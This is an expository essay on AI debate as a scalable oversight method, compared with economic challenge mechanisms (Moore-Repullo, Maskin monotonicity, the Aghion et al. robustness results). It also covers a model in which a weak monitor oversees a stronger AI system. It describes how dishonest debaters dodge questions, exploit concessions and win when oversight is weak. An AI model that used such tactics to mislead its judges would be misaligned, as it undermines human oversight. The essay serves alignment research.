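# AI debate and cross-examination as challenge mechanisms

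## The shared problem: learning the truth from parties who know more

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue about a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies a similar problem. An authority wants to make the right decision, but only other people know the facts it needs, and they have their own interests. Challenge mechanisms are one family of solutions. One party makes a report, another may dispute it, and a final test is designed to leave a party worse off for lying.

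Suppose a judge must decide whether a bridge may reopen after a flood. Two structural engineers have inspected it, and both know whether it is safe, but the judge cannot follow their calculations. She could order a load test, which is slow and expensive, so she wants to reach the right ruling without one.

### The implementation problem

Economists have general names for the parts of this case. The state is the fact that both engineers know and the judge does not (safe or unsafe). The judge is the planner. A rule *f* assigns the right outcome to each state, so *f*(safe) = reopen and *f*(unsafe) = keep closed. The judge knows the rule but not the state, so she writes a mechanism, which is a game whose rules set who may say what and when, and what outcome and payoffs follow. She has to write one mechanism for both states because she cannot tell them apart.

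Game theorists predict how the engineers will play by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A mechanism partially implements the rule if, in every state, at least one equilibrium leads to the right outcome. It fully implements the rule if, in every state, all of them do.

A mechanism can achieve partial implementation and still fall far short of full implementation. Suppose neither engineer cares what happens to the bridge. The judge asks each for a one-word report, follows the reports if they agree, and fines both engineers £1,000 if they differ. Honesty is an equilibrium, because an engineer who expects the other to tell the truth avoids the fine by telling it too. But both saying "safe" is also an equilibrium, whatever the condition of the bridge, and so is both saying "unsafe". If the reports match, the judge cannot tell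 which equilibrium produced them.

*Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) describes it as well known that the direct mechanism, in which each party reports what it knows, generally has undesired equilibria. A planner who wants full implementation must eliminate every equilibrium that leads to a wrong outcome by giving at least one party a reason to deviate from it. The fines cannot do this because they are the same whether the bridge is sound or cracked, so the engineers play the same game, with the same equilibria, in both states. Either what the parties want or what evidence can come to light has to vary with the truth.

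### Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium in two moves

A challenge can introduce that variation. One engineer, the claimant, reports first. If he reports "safe", the other engineer, the challenger, may accept the report or demand the load test. The claimant wants the bridge open because he works for the company that collects the tolls. If the bridge is unsafe, the payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Claimant | Challenger |
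| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant reports "unsafe" | 1 | 0 |
| Claimant reports "safe", challenger accepts | 3 | 0 |
| Claimant reports "safe", challenger demands the test, bridge fails | −5 | −1 |

The challenger loses 1 in the last row because preparing a challenge takes work.

This game has an honest Nash equilibrium, in which the claimant reports "unsafe" and the challenger plans to demand the test if she ever hears "safe". Given her plan, lying would give him −5 instead of 1. The plan doesn't reduce her payoff, since she never has to carry it out. But if he lied anyway, she would get −1 from demanding the test and 0 from accepting the report, so she would accept it, which makes her threat empty. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats by requiring strategies to be best replies from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. In this game's only subgame-perfect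 equilibrium, he lies and she accepts the report.

The court can repair the game by paying 2 to any challenger whom the test proves right. Challenging a lie now earns her 1, so her threat to challenge is credible and the claimant reports the truth. If the bridge is safe, a challenge would cost her 1 and win her nothing, so she accepts his true report. Even if she did challenge it, the bridge would pass the test and he would not be harmed. Every equilibrium now gives the right outcome in both states, and the court never runs the test.

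This example depends heavily on a perfectly reliable load test, but the classical constructions don't need one. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) takes as its benchmark a 1988 paper by the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo, which built a general "announcement-and-test mechanism" for parties who all know the state. Their test can be a choice that only an honest party would want to make, as in the buyer and seller case of the next section. When the planner can move money between the parties, almost any rule has a mechanism that delivers it as the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, according to *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026). Without any assumption about money, it is still an open question which rules can be implemented with two parties, although a complete answer exists for three or more. Debate normally has two parties, so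 it matters a good deal whether AI systems have anything like money.

### Debate as a training signal

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. People rate what a system produces, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from cases where this fails. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers could not have trained it by maximising human approval of each move, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to human experts.

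The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five parts:

1. Both agents see a question *q*.
2. Each agent states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements *s*₀, *s*₁, and so on up to a limit.
4. The judge reads all of this and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own probability of winning.

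The judge's instructions are in ordinary language, for instance to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments instead of covering every consideration, and an agent who abandons its line loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in her second turn, Bob should have won, because she would have conceded that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The hope is that one line, chosen by two strong opponents, is good evidence about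 the whole tree. Complexity theory makes this hope precise, with limits that depend on how much the judge can check.

The verdict is mainly used as a training reward. The agents play many games against copies of themselves, and training strengthens whatever wins. Once training is over, users can stop after the second step and take the answer without any debate. To save human time, a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can score most of the games. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the same idea to systems beyond human level, which could learn honesty through reinforcement learning if the set-up rewards it. The 2020 post *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* explains that a mechanism that lets laypeople reliably get helpful answers from human experts might also serve to train machines that know more than their trainers. If laypeople cannot reliably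 get such answers from human experts, training such machines on open-ended questions will probably be hard too.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Because this covers all equilibria, it is a hope for full implementation, although they do not use the term.

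Zero-sum payoffs help. The two engineers could settle on a shared lie because matching reports spared them both a fine, whereas no agreement to lie can leave both debaters better off. But zero-sum payoffs do not favour the truth by themselves, because if the judge finds a false argument as persuasive as a true one, the liar wins half the time. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate over whether a coin shows heads or tails, which is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The load test provided this check in the bridge case, but debate has to rely, at least at the last step, on the judge's own ability to recognise a good argument.

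Economists usually assume that players work out their best replies, but debaters have to find theirs by trial and adjustment during training. Irving and colleagues worry that this process could be unstable, with agents learning to be honest, forgetting how to defend against dishonesty, and then losing to the next dishonest opponent.

### How far the two literatures have met

Theorists of debate already work much as mechanism designers do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as rules of the game that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate them, which is very nearly the economist's definition of a mechanism. Its new protocol is meant to produce a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best whatever the other does. This is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy need only be a best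 reply to what the other player actually does.

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's agenda for economists, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, asked under what assumptions debate protocols fail, given what theorists know about how self-interested parties reveal information. It asked whether debate would have different equilibria under models of bounded rationality other than the computational limits that alignment researchers usually assume. It also suggested that subgame perfection may be too narrow for AI systems that can credibly signal commitments, perhaps by showing one another their code. Such commitments would matter in the bridge case, where a challenger who could prove that she will contest every lie, even at a loss, would need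 no reward from the court, but could also sell the claimant a binding promise of silence.

The fund drew more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and one of its first 60 grants went to a project on mechanism and information design led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. The fund has since closed to applications.

That grant supported *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which studies AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. An agent in the model can hide an ability but cannot fake one, so here too, what an agent can do in the game depends on the truth. The paper also answers the question about money, because rewards in training are numbers that a designer can raise without paying anybody. In one of its examples, the rewards have no upper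 limit. In this respect, implementation theory looks easier to apply to AI systems than to people.

Bergemann and colleagues' example of oversight comes fairly close to a challenge mechanism. A weak monitor can see how biased a stronger system is, but cannot see the state and may be biased itself. The monitor picks a reward schedule for the stronger system from a menu that the human has written. Each schedule cancels one level of bias, and tempts the stronger system to take certain extreme actions if the monitor has misstated that bias. If the monitor shades its report to pull the outcome its own way, the stronger system will in some states take an extreme action that the monitor likes even less. As long as the human knows an upper bound on the monitor's bias, the truthful schedule is the monitor's only best choice. As in the repaired bridge game, the monitor reports honestly to avoid a bad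 outcome that doesn't occur under honest play. But the stronger system cannot dispute the monitor's report. Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work, and they cite neither the 2018 debate proposal nor Moore and Repullo.

The closest link between the fields that share this problem is a paper by two computer scientists, Heckett and Conitzer (2025). *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* considers an uninformed judge who announces in advance a rule for choosing between two informed agents. In the running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have gone with higher or lower productivity. He believes that 32 of 40 past rises support one side and 8 support the other, but he doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists on opposite sides know every case. He has time to check only four examples from each, and both can easily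 supply four, so the examples alone tell him nothing.

He can measure how much choice each economist had. Under one rule that Heckett and Conitzer analyse, he announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The stronger side has 35,960 valid sets to choose from and the weaker side has 70, so the stronger side's best set ranks higher about 99.8% of the time. With one example each, the figure would be 80%. The judge checks eight facts and needs to understand nothing else about the subject. However, he must be able to verify those eight, and the right side must have many more arguments available, which is not true of every question. In general, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that does it quickly in all cases.

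Their agents each move once, at the same time, so neither can answer the other. Heckett and Conitzer point out that treating each agent's complete plan as a single move converts a debate of several rounds into this form, but makes the game far larger. The conversion preserves who wins but hides the sequence of claim, challenge and reply that debate and challenge mechanisms have in common.

No published work appears to match the stages of AI debate one by one with those of a challenge mechanism. The mapping in the following sections is therefore an interpretation, and it combines separate literatures that mostly don't discuss each other's problems.

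## How a challenge stage makes honesty pay, and what small doubts do to it

The fines for disagreeing failed because the two engineers played the same game in both states. This is an extreme case of a general limit that the economist Eric Maskin found in 1977. A mechanism judged by Nash equilibrium can treat two states differently only if the parties' preferences change between them in a particular way.

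### Maskin monotonicity

Suppose a rule *f* picks outcome *a* in state *s*. Now let the state change to *s′*, and suppose that *a* falls in nobody's ranking: any party who liked *a* at least as much as some alternative *b* before the change still does afterwards. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it then picks *a* in *s′* as well. Writing *u*ᵢ(*b*; *s*) for party *i*'s payoff from outcome *b* in state *s*, the rule must set *f*(*s′*) = *a* whenever

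*u*ᵢ(*a*; *s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*; *s*) implies *u*ᵢ(*a*; *s′*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*; *s′*), for every party *i* and every alternative *b*.

Maskin proved that a mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. To prove this, suppose a mechanism does fully implement the rule. In state *s*, the parties then have equilibrium strategies that lead to *a*, so no party prefers any outcome it could reach by deviating alone. When the state changes to *s′*, each party can still reach the same outcomes, because the mechanism is the same in every state. Since *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking, nobody prefers any of those outcomes to *a* now. The old strategies are therefore still an equilibrium in *s′*, and they still produce *a*. Full implementation requires every equilibrium in *s′* to produce *f*(*s′*), so *f*(*s′*) must be *a*.

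The engineers had identical preferences in both states, so monotonicity would have allowed only a rule that ignores the condition of the bridge.

Monotonicity seems reasonable for a rule that only decides whether to build something, but it is harder to accept when the rule also decides who pays. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) consider a group of households deciding whether to pay for a new bridge. If it is right to build the bridge, it is surely still right when everybody wants it more. Now suppose each household would pay up to 1, the bridge costs less than the number of households, and the first household then comes to value it at 100. The group should build in both cases, and many people would want the first household to contribute more in the second. But no household finds the original plan less attractive than before, so monotonicity requires the contributions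 to stay the same. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) gives another example, in which employers violate monotonicity by paying more to workers who have better offers elsewhere.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) uses a simpler example of a sale, taken from earlier work by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has one item, which is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low. The buyer and seller can both see the quality but a court cannot, so they cannot rely on a contract that sets a price for each quality. They want a mechanism under which the item is always sold and the buyer always pays what it is worth to him.

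This rule is not monotonic. When quality goes from low to high, an outcome that gives the buyer the item with probability *k* becomes worth 4*k* more to him. A guaranteed sale at 10 gains 4, the most any outcome can gain, so nothing he ranked below it can now rank above it. The seller cares only about money, so her ranking doesn't change. Monotonicity therefore requires a price of 10 for the high-quality item as well. By Maskin's theorem, no mechanism can deliver the right price for each quality in every Nash equilibrium.

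### Report, challenge and choice

The buyer's preferences do change with quality, but the buyer's ranking of the sale at 10 against other outcomes does not. Monotonicity requires a change in how somebody ranks the outcome *a* itself. Moore and Repullo realized that a mechanism with several stages can use a change in how somebody ranks any two outcomes, *x* and *y*, even if the planner wants neither. The planner needs a sequence of moves that leads to a choice between them.

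Such a change is a preference reversal. When the parties can pay each other, Moore and Repullo's mechanism uses it in three steps:

1. The claimant reports a state *r*.
2. The challenger may agree, in which case the planner carries out the outcome that the rule assigns to *r*. Or the challenger may dispute the report by naming a different state *c*.
3. After a challenge, the claimant pays a fine *F* and chooses between option *x* at price *p* and option *y* at price *q*.

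For each pair of states *r* and *c*, the planner selects the options and prices in advance so that two inequalities hold, where *v* is the value of an option to the claimant:

*v*(*x*; *r*) − *p* > *v*(*y*; *r*) − *q*

*v*(*x*; *c*) − *p* < *v*(*y*; *c*) − *q*

A claimant who reported truthfully prefers *x* (the first inequality), while one who lied and whom the challenger has corrected with the truth prefers *y* (the second). The claimant's choice therefore reveals who was right without the planner having to inspect anything, whereas the court in the flood case needed a load test to find out.

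The claimant pays *F* whichever option he picks, so the fine doesn't affect his choice, and the planner can make it large enough to deter any lie. If the claimant picks *y*, the challenger receives *q* + *F*. If he picks *x*, the challenger receives *p* − *F*, where *F* is in effect a fine for a false accusation, and the planner keeps both fines. When each party knows something that the planner needs, they swap roles in a second round. With more than two parties, the mechanism needs, for each party, only one other person who knows the truth about that party.

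Moore and Repullo also worked out the general requirement for implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. If outcome *a* is right in one state and wrong in another, there must be a finite chain of outcomes that starts at *a* and ends in a pair of outcomes that some party ranks differently in the two states. At each earlier link, some party must weakly prefer the current outcome to the next one in the state where *a* is right, so that nobody wants to start down the chain when the report is true. This requirement is weak, and it nearly always holds when the parties care about money or another divisible good, in which case three stages are enough.

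The mechanisms used to prove the general theorem are much less attractive than the three steps above. Parties move simultaneously and may get to choose the outcome by naming the highest number, and Moore and Repullo say they built these mechanisms to show what is possible, not what is realistic. With three or more parties, the planner can spot a lone dissenter, but when there are only two and they contradict each other, the planner cannot tell who is accusing whom of lying. The general two-party mechanism therefore relies on the threat of an outcome that both dislike. The three-step version avoids this difficulty because only one party makes a claim at a time.

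### The buyer and the seller

In the sale, the buyer is the claimant and the seller is the challenger. In the mechanism that Aghion and colleagues analyse, the buyer first announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and takes the item. If he announces "low" and the seller does not object, he pays 10.

If the seller challenges him, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party, who then offers him the item for 6. If he accepts, she receives both the 6 and the 9. If he refuses, she also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the item. The coin toss is option *x* and the sale at 6 is option *y*. The payoffs are as follows.

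| What happens | Buyer, high quality | Seller, high quality | Buyer, low quality | Seller, low quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer announces "high" | 0 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts at 6 | −1 | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

In the bottom row, Aghion and colleagues value the seller's 50% chance of keeping the item at half of what the item is worth to the buyer. If she has no use for the item, she gets −9 instead, which makes a failed challenge even worse for her.

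Suppose quality is high and the buyer has announced "low". We solve the game backwards from the last move. Once the seller has challenged him, he has lost the fine whatever he does next. Buying at 6 gives him 14 − 6 = 8, and the coin toss is worth 14/2 = 7, so he buys. The seller can foresee that a challenge will bring her 15 and letting the report stand only 10, so she challenges. The buyer can foresee that lying will leave him with 8 − 9 = −1 and announcing "high" will leave him with 0, so he tells the truth.

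If quality is low, buying at 6 would give the buyer 4, but the coin toss is worth 5 to him, so he would refuse the offer. A challenge would leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so she does not make one. The buyer announces "low" and gets 0, whereas "high" would have cost him 4. In both states, honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine.

Other prices and fines would also work. A buyer who values the item at *w* prefers a sale at 6 to a coin toss if *w* − 6 is greater than *w*/2, that is, if *w* is above 12. Any price between 5 and 7 puts this dividing line between 10 and 14, and so separates honest buyers from liars. The fine must exceed 8, because a buyer caught lying ends up with 8 minus the fine, which must be less than the 0 he gets for honesty.

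Maskin's theorem still holds for this game, which has a bad Nash equilibrium when quality is high. In that equilibrium, the buyer announces "low" and plans to refuse the offer if challenged. A challenge would then cost the seller money, so she doesn't make one. Subgame perfection rules this out because the threat is empty. The buyer knows the item is worth 14, so he would accept the offer if challenged. The mechanism therefore depends on what the buyer would do at a point that honest play never reaches, and on the seller being confident that he would buy. With the payoffs in the table, she gains from a challenge only if she thinks he is more than roughly 75% likely to buy.

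### Why an honest buyer can talk the seller out of a challenge

The backward reasoning assumed that quality is common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if this is only almost true. Their model keeps the same payoffs and changes only the parties' information. Neither party sees quality directly, but each receives a private signal, "high" or "low", that is nearly always correct.

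In their first example, the buyer's signal is far more reliable than the seller's. The seller's error rate is roughly a small number ε, and the buyer's is ε². If ε is 1% and the two qualities are equally common, a million items would give these figures.

| Buyer's signal | Seller's signal | High-quality items | Low-quality items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | high | 494,950 | 25 |
| high | low | 5,000 | 25 |
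| low | high | 25 | 5,000 |
| low | low | 25 | 494,950 |

Suppose the buyer always reports his signal honestly and the seller's own signal is "high". Before he reports, she is 99% sure that quality is high. Then he announces "low". Since she believes he is honest, she concludes that his signal was "low" and that she is in the third row of the table, where low-quality items outnumber high-quality ones by 200 to 1. She now believes her own signal was mistaken. A challenge would lose her money, so she lets the report stand.

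But the buyer can work this out too. If his signal is "high" and he announces "low", she will reason the same way, and he will get an item worth 14 for 10. He therefore gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption that he always reports honestly. So there is no equilibrium in which each party plays a definite strategy and the buyer always tells the truth.

The seller's evidence is no worse than before, but she now gives more weight to the buyer's word. A challenger has to trust her own information over the report, and she has less reason to do that the more honest she expects the claimant to be.

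Aghion and colleagues show that an equilibrium in which the buyer lies now and then, and the seller stays suspicious enough to challenge, cannot come close to honesty as the errors shrink. If the seller almost always challenged a lie, the buyer would strictly prefer the truth and never lie. The seller would then believe every report, and the previous argument would apply again.

The errors in this example can be arbitrarily small. Aghion and colleagues point out that, for small enough errors, both parties are nearly sure of the state, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on. The argument requires only that the buyer's signal is much more likely to be right when the two signals conflict. That is a natural assumption when the signals are about the buyer's own tastes, or when the claimant is the greater expert, which is one of the situations debate is supposed to handle.

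### How a bad equilibrium comes back

Aghion and colleagues' other example shows that small doubts can make the wrong outcome an equilibrium, as well as undermining exact honesty. They change the signals so that neither party's is better than the other's, but conflicting signals nearly always mean that quality is low. If ε is 1% and high and low quality are equally common, about 33 high-quality items in a million produce conflicting signals, compared with 5,000 low-quality ones.

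Now suppose the buyer announces "low" whatever his signal, and the seller never challenges because he would refuse the offer if she did. This is the bad Nash equilibrium from the original game, where his refusal was an empty threat. Here the threat is no longer empty. A buyer with a "high" signal who unexpectedly faces a challenge can't infer the reason from the seller's strategy, because she was never supposed to challenge. If he concludes that she saw a "low" signal, then the two signals conflict, so quality is almost certainly low. He is then right to refuse, because the coin toss gives him 5 and the purchase gives him 4.

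If a seller's signal was "high" and she expects a refusal, she gets about −2 from a challenge and 10 from staying silent. So she stays silent, and the buyer pays 10 for an item that is almost certainly worth 14.

A challenge can persuade the buyer that the seller has bad news about the item, because the theory puts only loose limits on beliefs after a surprise. Aghion and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which requires each party's strategy to be a best reply at every point given its beliefs, and those beliefs to be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if the parties occasionally made mistakes. If sellers with a "low" signal are much more prone to challenge by mistake than sellers with a "high" one, the buyer is right to infer a low signal from a challenge. Under common knowledge he could not have inferred this, because he would have known that quality was high and that the seller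 knew it too. A little doubt allows him to hold this belief, which supports the bad equilibrium.

Aghion and colleagues then extend this result from one mechanism to all of them, at least when the numbers of states and possible messages are finite. If a mechanism with stages implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, some doubts about the state give it a sequential equilibrium whose outcome stays wrong in at least one state, however small the doubts become. The proof reuses Maskin's argument. Because the rule is not monotonic, the strategies that are right in one state must also be a Nash equilibrium in another state, where their outcome is wrong. Subgame perfection rules out that equilibrium because it depends on a threat that isn't credible, but suitably chosen doubts make the threat credible.

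So adding stages appeared to let planners do without monotonicity, but only under common knowledge. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) calls this limitation the main negative result of its period and says it made monotonicity the central condition again.

The theorem applies only to particular patterns of doubt, and other patterns may do no harm. It shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but not that people would play it or that no good equilibrium survives alongside it. Still, the existence of a bad equilibrium is already a failure for a planner who wants full implementation and doesn't know exactly what the parties are unsure of. Laboratory experiments have since tested how much of this problem appears in practice.

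Aghion and colleagues show that when payoffs are linear in money, a planner can implement any monotonic rule in a way that still works when people have small doubts. But the rules that people usually want in contracts, including paying what something is worth, are not monotonic.

### Settling for almost the right outcome

One response is virtual implementation, which requires the mechanism to deliver the right outcome with probability close to 1 instead of every time. This slightly weaker requirement helps considerably because it lets the planner build the preference reversal into the outcome itself.

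Suppose the rule in the sale example now reserves a 1% chance for a different result. In the low state, the buyer gets the item for 10 with probability 99%, and a coin toss decides who has it with probability 1%. In the high state, he pays 14 with probability 99% and gets the item for 6 with probability 1%. An alternative to the low-state outcome replaces its 1% chance of a coin toss with a 1% chance of buying at 6. A low-value buyer prefers the original, because the coin toss is worth 5 to him and buying at 6 is worth only 4. A high-value buyer prefers the alternative, because buying at 6 is worth 8 to him and the coin toss only 7. This reversal now involves the outcome the rule has chosen, so monotonicity no longer requires the same price in both states. The same comparison also works from the high state to the low one.

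The drawback is that the planner must sometimes carry out a result that everyone knows is bad. In 1% of low-quality cases the item goes to a coin toss, although the mechanism was meant to ensure that it always changes hands. The buyer and the seller would both want to renegotiate at that point, so the mechanism works only if the planner can hold them to the result. Aghion and colleagues mention another weakness and credit the point to the economist Matthew Jackson. The reversal rests on a 1% chance, so the buyer must weigh that chance exactly in proportion to its probability. If his preferences over gambles depart even slightly from this, the effect can outweigh the small difference that the planner relies on.

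*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) makes a different concession. Its mechanism, for parties who must spend resources to learn the state, is robust to small changes in their preferences but achieves only partial implementation, so wrong equilibria may remain. The paper also explains why full implementation is often impossible. If the parties do not care how the outcome relates to the state, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody learns it, so no mechanism can fully implement any rule that depends on the state, even approximately. Debaters who care only about winning are in much the same position when the judge can check nothing, as with the coin that nobody reveals. Full implementation is possible when one party's preferences depend on the state in a way that fits the rule closely enough, but then the planner can ignore the other party.

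### Changing the mechanism or the assumptions

Other economists have kept the goal of full implementation and redesigned the game. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, propose two-stage Simultaneous Report mechanisms, which fully implement any rule when the parties have complete information. Two of these five economists, Richard Holden and Takashi Kunimoto, also worked on the 2012 theorem.

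Simultaneous reporting seems to address the first problem above. The buyer persuaded the seller to disregard her own signal because she heard his report before acting. If she has to report before hearing his, he cannot influence what she says.

Chen and colleagues also replace subgame-perfect equilibrium with initial rationalizability. Each player begins by assuming that the others are rational, that they assume the same of each other, and so on. Players do not need to predict one another's strategies correctly, and after an unexpected move they may believe anything. These assumptions are weaker than those of equilibrium, so the mechanism has to work for a wider range of behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanism is also robust to small amounts of incomplete information, and they report that it performed well with people in the laboratory.

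The 2012 theorem covers simultaneous moves as well as moves in turn, so if a finite mechanism fully implements a rule that is not monotonic, some small doubts should still give it a bad sequential equilibrium. The robustness that Chen and colleagues prove therefore presumably concerns a narrower range of doubts than the theorem allows, or a different standard of success. Their design also gives up the order of play in which one party makes a claim and the other hears it before deciding whether to object. That order makes the original mechanism resemble a debate.

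*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only doubts consistent with this. That restriction may well exclude the bad equilibrium above, which arose when neither party had the better signal. It gives less reason to exclude the example where honesty unravelled, because the buyer did have the better signal there, and that advantage kept the seller from challenging him.

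A slight preference for honesty would also help. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, assume that each party has at least a slight preference for telling the truth. If the planner can also punish each party suitably, a condition they call separable punishment, then a simple mechanism can implement any rule, monotonic or not. The players need only two rounds of reasoning. They discard strategies that are worse whatever the others do, and then discard those that have become worse as a result. The result depends on the assumed preference for honesty, which Aghion and colleagues deliberately excluded from their own analysis because the planner invents the messages and it is natural to suppose that people care only about the messages' consequences. The assumption would be even more awkward for AI systems, since a preference for honesty is part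 of what debate is meant to produce.

Finally, some designers accept that the theorem applies to their mechanisms and measure robustness in another way. *Price &amp; Choose* (2022) presents a two-player mechanism for a rule that its own analysis shows is not monotonic, so small doubts can give it a bad equilibrium. The paper instead examines players who know the state but only approximately maximise their payoffs. This kind of robustness is reasonable to want, especially when players learn by trial and error, but it doesn't protect against small doubts about the state. The seller in the 2012 example stays silent even though he makes no mistakes in his reasoning.

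## Debate mapped stage by stage onto a challenge mechanism

Debate has counterparts to the sale's report, challenge, buyer's reply and fine for lying. They are easiest to see in the rules that Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and two colleagues developed at OpenAI in late 2019 and described in the 2020 post *Writeup*. Their earlier debates had been free exchanges of text, and the dishonest side often managed to dodge questions. For example, when an honest debater asked about an iceberg of uneven density, the other pretended not to understand and asked a question of his own. The new rules make both sides commit to specific claims and then argue about a single one.

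The table below matches each stage of a debate to a stage of a challenge mechanism. The last column traces a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the claimant says nine.

| Stage | Buyer and seller | Debate under the 2020 rules | Debate about primes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Buyer announces the quality | Claimant gives an answer and supporting subclaims | "Nine: five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20" |
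| Challenge | Seller disputes the announcement | Challenger objects to a subclaim or to the argument's structure | "Only four up to 10" |
| Counter-claim | Buyer accepts or refuses the offer | Claimant concedes the objection or contests it | "Five: three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10" |
| Test stage | The same choice reveals what the item is worth to him | Judge rules on the last narrow claim | Judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10 |
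| Fine | Buyer pays 9 | Claimant loses the whole debate | Claimant loses |

### One debate from report to ruling

A round begins with a claim and an objection, in this case "nine" and "eight". Each debater then writes an argument of two to four supporting claims in at most 250 characters. The claimant writes that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Unlike the buyer's one-word report, this argument has parts, which have to add up to nine. Since the true total is eight, at least one part must be false, and the challenger knows which one.

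The claimant and the challenger submit their arguments at the same time, and each may attack the other's. The team wanted this symmetry because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only criticize a persuasive dishonest argument.

The challenger may then object to a subclaim or to the way the subclaims fit together. Here the claimant's sum is correct, so the challenger objects to a subclaim, saying that there are only four primes up to 10. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 prime-counting debate, the challenger only has to point to the half of the range where the count is wrong, and the claimant then has to split that half in two. Each step halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would come down to one number after about 30 steps.

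The claimant must now concede the objection or contest it. If he concedes, the objection becomes part of his argument, which then adds up to eight. So he contests it, and a new round begins with "five primes up to 10" as the claim and "four" as the objection. He argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. She objects that there is only one from 6 to 10, and he contests that too.

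The debate ends when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or when no contested objection remains. The judge then rules on the last claim, which requires checking only five numbers: 6, 8 and 10 are even, 9 is 3 × 3, and 7 is prime. The judge finds for the challenger, which settles the whole debate. Nobody checks the count from 11 to 20, because both debaters accepted it and the judge must treat whatever they agree on as true. Similarly, a report in Moore and Repullo's mechanism stands if nobody challenges it.

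In a debate, losing replaces the fine. The fine in the sale had to be large enough to cancel the buyer's gain from lying. A debater who wants only to win gains nothing from the false answer itself, so the penalty doesn't have to cancel any outside gain. If a liar loses with probability *d* and an honest debater loses with probability *e*, a debater does better by being honest whenever *d* is greater than *e*, however small the stakes.

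False accusations carry the same penalty. If the challenger had objected to the true count from 11 to 20, the claimant could have contested the objection, shown it was wrong, and won the debate with a false answer. *Writeup* leaves open how to choose among several contested objections, and the team let the dishonest debater pick, to be cautious. A challenger who adds one bad objection to several good ones should therefore expect the bad one to decide the debate.

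Concession is the loosest match. A buyer who accepts the offer reveals that the item is worth more than 12 to him, whatever anyone believes about his character. A debater's concession is harder to interpret. If a debate ends because nobody has contested an objection, then under the rules, the judge should assume that each conceded objection was probably valid and that no other obvious ones existed. The team was fairly sure this inference was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning will raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and an honest one will contest it only if that gives her better odds than conceding. What a concession means depends on the debaters' strategies, which in turn depend on how the judge interprets concessions. The seller faced a similar problem in deciding how much to believe an honest buyer.

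### Debaters who want only to win

The correspondence breaks down at the test stage. The buyer's choice revealed the quality because his preference between the two options depended on it. A debater facing two options will take whichever gives a better chance of winning, and this preference is the same whatever the truth is. The value *v* of an option then no longer depends on the state, and the two inequalities that Moore and Repullo's planner has to satisfy become

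*v*(*x*) − *p* > *v*(*y*) − *q*

*v*(*x*) − *p* < *v*(*y*) − *q*

No options and prices can satisfy both.

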